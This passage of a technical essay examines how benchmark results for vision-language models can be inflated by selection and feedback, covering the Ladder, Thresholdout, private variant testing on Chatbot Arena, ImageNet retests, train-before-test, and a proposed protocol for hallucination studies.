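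A public sample is of limited help. In Humanity's First Exam, 28 of the 136 families are public. Even if outside reviewers checked all 28 and found no errors, up to 12 of the 136 families could still be flawed (at 95% confidence, treating the public families as a random sample). The best model's shortfall on the strictest score is equivalent to about 10 families, so a flawless public sample could not rule out that the remaining failures are mostly errors in the answer key.

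The organisers' checks reduce this risk. Four people answered each original question, and the team kept a family only if at least three were right. A further audit removed 115 of the remaining 251 families for problems such as ambiguity, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. The removal of nearly half the families shows that the audit was thorough and that such problems are common in unaudited questions.

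### Consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*

Most benchmarks score one answer per question. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each prompt and estimated how often a model would be right every time. If *c* of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \bigg/ \binom{6}{4}$$

The family score multiplies this figure across the four prompts, so it requires 16 correct answers. A model that always answers three of the prompts correctly, and gets the fourth right five times out of six, has an average accuracy of 95.8% but a family score of 5/15, or 33%.

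The table shows the five best models and Anthropic's best, which came ninth. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the family score for visual questions such as counting objects and reading signs.

| Model | Single tries | All 16 answers right | All 16 right, vision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
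| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 62.4 |

The top five models average 85.8% on the family score. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception, which more reasoning did little to improve. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and algorithms but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision.

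The "reliability gap" is the difference between solving a family of prompts at least once and solving it every time, but it also includes consistent failure. A model that always fails one prompt in a family of four and always solves the other three counts as able to solve the family but unreliable. GPT-6.2 Astra's failures are mostly of this kind. If its errors were random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give a family score of about 70%. It scores 92.4% because it gets about 11 prompts wrong almost every time and nearly all the others right every time.

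Those few prompts most need checking for wrong labels. A second AI model flagged only 3% of the 18 models' wrong answers as possibly defensible. This is reassuring about the benchmark as a whole, but it amounts to roughly 170 answers, more than twice GPT-6.2 Astra's total errors. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although the team's audit had found its answer unambiguous.

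The selection of prompts may also have affected the ranking. Each prompt had to cause at least one error in a panel of older models, none of which is among the 18 ranked models. This avoids the direct bias of DASH-B, but models from the same company may share weaknesses. Three of the panel's seven models came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and OpenAI's models took four of the top six places. OpenAI's models may be better, but comparing scores on the prompts that each company's panel models failed would show whether the selection helped OpenAI's models.

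The test also does not show that people are more consistent than these models, because the people tested did not repeat questions or answer the variants. Individual people answered 90.8% of the final original questions correctly, which is lower than the top models' single-try accuracy on the full set. The benchmark measures perception more than hallucination. Only 3 of its 136 families focus on recognising that something did not happen or does not exist, so a hallucination benchmark would need to apply the same repeated scoring to many more questions about absent objects.

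## Limiting what developers learn from a test

Developers can learn about a test from its scores even when its images and answers are secret. A developer who runs 20 checkpoints on a hidden test and releases the best one has fitted that choice to the test. The same happens when developers use the scores to choose a threshold, a value of β or which of several methods to publish.

### How much the best of several scores overstates quality

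Suppose that 20 models are equally good and that their measurement errors are independent. All differences between their scores are then luck, and the best score lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. For a rate *p* measured on *n* items, picking the best of *k* such models inflates the score by about

$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *c_k* is 0.85 for 3 models, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table applies this to three hallucination tests, in percentage points.

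| Test | Standard error | Inflation, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-s near 50%, 500 images | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| POPE accuracy near 87%, 3,000 questions | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Hallucination rate near 50%, MMHal-Bench's 96 questions | 5.1 | 9.5 |

Lower is better for CHAIR-s, so 20 models with a true rate of 50% would produce a winner at about 46%.

Models tested on the same images have correlated errors. If the correlation is ρ for every pair of models, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves every figure in the last column. However, POPE's figure may be too low because POPE has six questions about each image, so 3,000 answers contain less information than 3,000 independent ones would.

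Some published gains are no larger than this. In the comparison that Compagnoni and colleagues compiled for LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD lowers CHAIR-s by 2.0 points. OPERA, another decoding method, lowers it by 2.8, and Woodpecker, which corrects finished descriptions with help from GPT-3.5, lowers it by 4.8. VCD's gain on POPE's random set under greedy decoding was 1.5 points. On MMHal-Bench's scale of 0 to 6, choosing the highest-scoring of 20 equally good models would add about 0.4 points if ratings have a standard deviation of 2. Factual augmentation added 0.3 points over ordinary reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. A reader who doesn't know how many variants a team tried can't rule out that it chose from 20, though these figures don't show that any team did.

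Luck of this kind cannot explain the largest gains. CHAIR-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-s by 36 points, and its developers chose the checkpoint using separate data. The doubts about that result concern what CHAIR measures.

### The Ladder

A developer who uses each score to decide what to submit next can learn much more from a test than one who only picks the best of several finished models. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on the scoring system of Kaggle, a website where teams compete to predict hidden answers. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among them.

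Each of these submissions agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up those small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions on 3,000 yes-or-no questions would produce a final submission scoring about 63%. It would score 50% on new questions, because the attacker never looked at an image.

The Ladder is Blum and Hardt's defence. The organiser keeps the answers, picks a step size η and does the following for each submission:

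1. Compute the submission's error rate on the hidden test.
2. If it is lower than the last released figure by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and release it.
3. Otherwise, release the old figure again.

Suppose η is 1 point and a developer's last released error rate is 13%. A new model with an error rate of 12.6% gets 13% again, so the developer cannot tell whether it is slightly better or much worse. A model with an error rate of 11.8% gets 12%.

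Each release must lower the figure by a minimum amount, so there can be only about 1/η of them. This limits how many different sequences of feedback a developer could ever receive, and the proof adds up the chance of a large error over all of them. For *k* submissions and *n* test items, the gap between the released figure and the true error of the best submission so far grows no faster than

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

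Under ordinary scoring, the attack produces a gap that grows like √(*k*/*n*). No scoring system can guarantee a gap smaller than about √(log *k*/*n*).

The guarantee is too weak to be much use for tests as small as those for hallucination. With 3,000 questions, 20 submissions and the best choice of η, the theorem guarantees only that the released figure is within about 21 points of the true value, at 95% confidence. If the developer fixes the same 20 models before seeing any score, a standard bound narrows this to 3.3 points. For a small test, fixing the list of models in advance gives a much stronger guarantee than controlling the feedback.

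In practice, though, the Ladder did better than its worst-case bounds suggest. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, Kaggle's scoring became strongly biased while the Ladder's bias stayed small. That experiment used a version that has no fixed η and releases a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models. For example, if two models differ on 100 of 500 images in whether their captions contain an invented object, the new one must score about 2 points better to have its score released.

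Blum and Hardt also reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's system, with a few swaps among the top ten. The competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking but not that the competition needed it.

A developer can get around the limit on feedback by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder releases a single score, whereas a hallucination test should release at least two, one for invented objects and one for coverage. An organiser could run a separate Ladder for each score, but every added Ladder would give developers more information about the test.

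### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm, Thresholdout, that compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on a hidden holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The algorithm stops returning scores when the budget runs out. The threshold is also slightly random, to hide its exact value.

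Suppose the threshold is 2 points, and 82% of a model's descriptions are free of invented objects on the training images and 81% on the holdout. The developer receives 82% and learns only that the training figure was about right. If the figures are 90% and 83%, the developer receives something like 83.2% and loses one unit of budget.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any single item can affect a published answer. If no single image affects the answers much, the developer cannot fit a model to particular images. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

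These results describe growth rates, and the constants are large. The theorem requires a holdout of about 4.5 million items to answer 20 questions within 5 points at 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. But Dwork and colleagues showed in an experiment on synthetic data that the algorithm prevents overfitting, so it may work on much smaller sets than the proof requires. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a narrower use, in which scientists explore freely on other data and use the holdout only to confirm their results before publication.

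Neither method protects against coupling through the metric. A model that fills its captions with objects CHAIR does not check, such as lamp posts, will get a good CHAIR score on both the training images and the holdout, so Thresholdout would correctly show no overfitting to the images.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Large-scale selection has occurred on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time.

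Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many private variants of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the separate leaderboard for vision. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

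To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, an open vision-language model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

The platform, by then renamed LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, and that a policy it had published in March 2024 allows any company to test private variants. The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. In one place, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena's own simulation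 gave 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the platform, explains part of the disagreement. Variants can differ in real quality as well as in luck, and the large simulated gains include both. The platform argues that the benchmark works as intended when a company uses it to find its best model. In its view, only the part of the gain due to luck is bias, and that part shrinks as new votes arrive.

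LMArena's figure of 11 points looks about right given its assumptions. With 3,000 votes and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. But the Aya-Vision-8B scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high. Luck could therefore move a model past several rivals at first, but it cannot plausibly explain a lasting 100-point lead.

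Li and colleagues note that human raters often prefer fluent or long answers to accurate ones. A company that picks the variant with the most votes may therefore pick the one that best suits the voters' taste, and new votes will confirm the choice if the new voters share that taste. Singh and colleagues found a related effect when they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 prompts, so the result may not apply to the live site.

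The reply also does not solve the problem of undisclosed scores. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the platform's first public response did not address this, the point that interested him most. Without the number of variants and their scores, outsiders cannot calculate how much to subtract from the winning variant's score.

The platform has since changed its rules. Under the policy of LMArena (2025), a score stayed "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived, but only if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Under the current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena labels the score of any model that was tested anonymously as preliminary until enough votes arrive after its release. Waiting for new votes addresses scores that were high by luck, but companies may still test several variants and keep the other scores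 private. Singh and colleagues had asked the platform to publish every score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time.

### Rankings that survived a new test

If developers' choices badly distorted benchmarks, the top models should drop in the rankings on new test items. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this for image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category. They built new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, both of which researchers had used for almost ten years. They took the images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions.

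Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the relation between the two scores was close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

The slope is evidence against overfitting. Later models' scores fell slightly less than earlier models' scores, although later models had been tuned more on the original test and should have lost the most if tuning had inflated their scores. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were somewhat harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

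Blum and Hardt had suggested that reusing a test might do so little harm because researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder's rule by hand.

This is the best evidence that selection alone need not ruin a benchmark, but hallucination tests are much smaller than ImageNet. ImageNet's original scores have margins of error of about 0.35 points, so picking the best scorer among 20 equally good models inflates its score by only about 0.3 points, compared with 4.2 for CHAIR-s. Even on ImageNet, close competitors changed places, as the first model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first.

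The new ImageNet test also kept the old metric, categories and labelling procedure. It could show whether models had adapted to particular images, but not whether they had adapted to the way ImageNet defines its categories. Neuhaus and Hein changed the ranking on POPE considerably just by correcting the labels. New images selected and labelled in the old way would probably not have revealed the labelling errors.

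### Training every model before the test

Hardt, who co-wrote both the Ladder and the reusable holdout paper, has more recently worked on the opposite approach, in which an evaluator trains all the models on the task before testing them. This can remove the difference between developers who have already trained on tasks like the test and those who have not, which outsiders can rarely find out.

The idea grew out of *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2024). The paper reports that newer language models scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 17 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After equal fine-tuning on the task, the gap disappeared. Much of the apparent progress on these two tests had therefore come from better preparation for them.

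Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended this to 61 text models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training data, chose the best checkpoint on a validation set and then ran the test. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With this fine-tuning, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

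The method needs at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, which small tests such as MMHal-Bench do not have. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses only one example, followed by reinforcement learning on the test questions. It reports a similar improvement in agreement between GSM8K and another mathematics test.

For hallucination, the approach seems best suited to yes-or-no questions. An evaluator could fine-tune every vision-language model on the same POPE-style questions about other photographs. This should remove much of the difference in how readily models answer "yes" and leave more of the difference in what they can recognise. Equal training makes a comparison fairer only if the metric stays useful when models are trained to improve it, so the approach would work badly with CHAIR. Training every model to lower its CHAIR score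 would teach them all to leave objects out.

It also measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, whereas someone choosing a model to describe photographs for blind users needs to know how often the released version invents things. To measure that, the evaluator has to test the model as it is and keep the test out of its training data.

### A protocol for a hallucination study

A team that wants to show that a training method reduces hallucination could proceed as follows:

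1. Use different images for training, selection and the final test, and search the three sets for copies, which may have raised OpenCLIP's score on ImageNet.
2. Use a different object list at each stage, since TLC-A's gains on CHAIR did not carry over to OpenCHAIR.
3. Use judges from different model families at each stage, since a judge can favour models trained on its own or a close relative's output.
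4. Write down the selection rule in advance, including a minimum coverage. Replace the current checkpoint only if the new one is better by more than one standard error of the difference, as in the Ladder.
5. Fix the number of final runs in advance and publish all of them.
6. Have an independent team keep the final test and run the models on it.
7. Publish a table of what the stages shared.

The first three steps are based on experiments, but each experiment examined one kind of sharing and none tested the whole protocol. The evidence on judges comes from text models. The one-standard-error rule worked in Blum and Hardt's simulation, but they call their use of it mainly heuristic.

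Statistics can justify limiting the number of final runs but do not determine the limit. Three runs are a reasonable choice because they show some of the variation between training runs while adding little inflation to the reported result. If CHAIR-s is near 50%, picking the best of three equally good models makes the result look better than it is by an average of 1 point with about 1,800 test images, compared with 1.9 points with the usual 500.

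Whether to use an independent tester is a matter of judgement. An outside team makes it harder for developers to repeat a disappointing run without reporting it, but the team can have commercial ties, and others cannot check labels that it keeps secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is about the risks of such private evaluation. A sensible compromise is for the tester to publish the images and labels after the study and use new ones in the next study.

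The disclosure table costs almost nothing. For an invented study, it might look like this:

| | Training | Selection | Final test | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | MSCOCO training photographs | 1,000 photographs from another collection | 1,800 new photographs | No copies found |
| Object list | MSCOCO's 80 classes | A second list of 300 classes | Everything that annotators saw | Common objects appear on all three |
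| Metric | F1 over objects | F1 over objects | Invented objects and coverage, reported separately | Formula shared by training and selection |
| Judge | None | A model from company A | People | No |
| Prompt | "Describe this image." | "Describe this image." | "Describe this image." | Yes |
| Scores the team saw | At every training step | For 20 checkpoints | For 3 runs, after the last choice | No final scores before the last choice |

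A reader of this table would know to ask whether the improvement holds for other prompts, since CHAIR scores can depend heavily on the wording. The tester could find out by repeating the three final runs with a prompt the team has never used.
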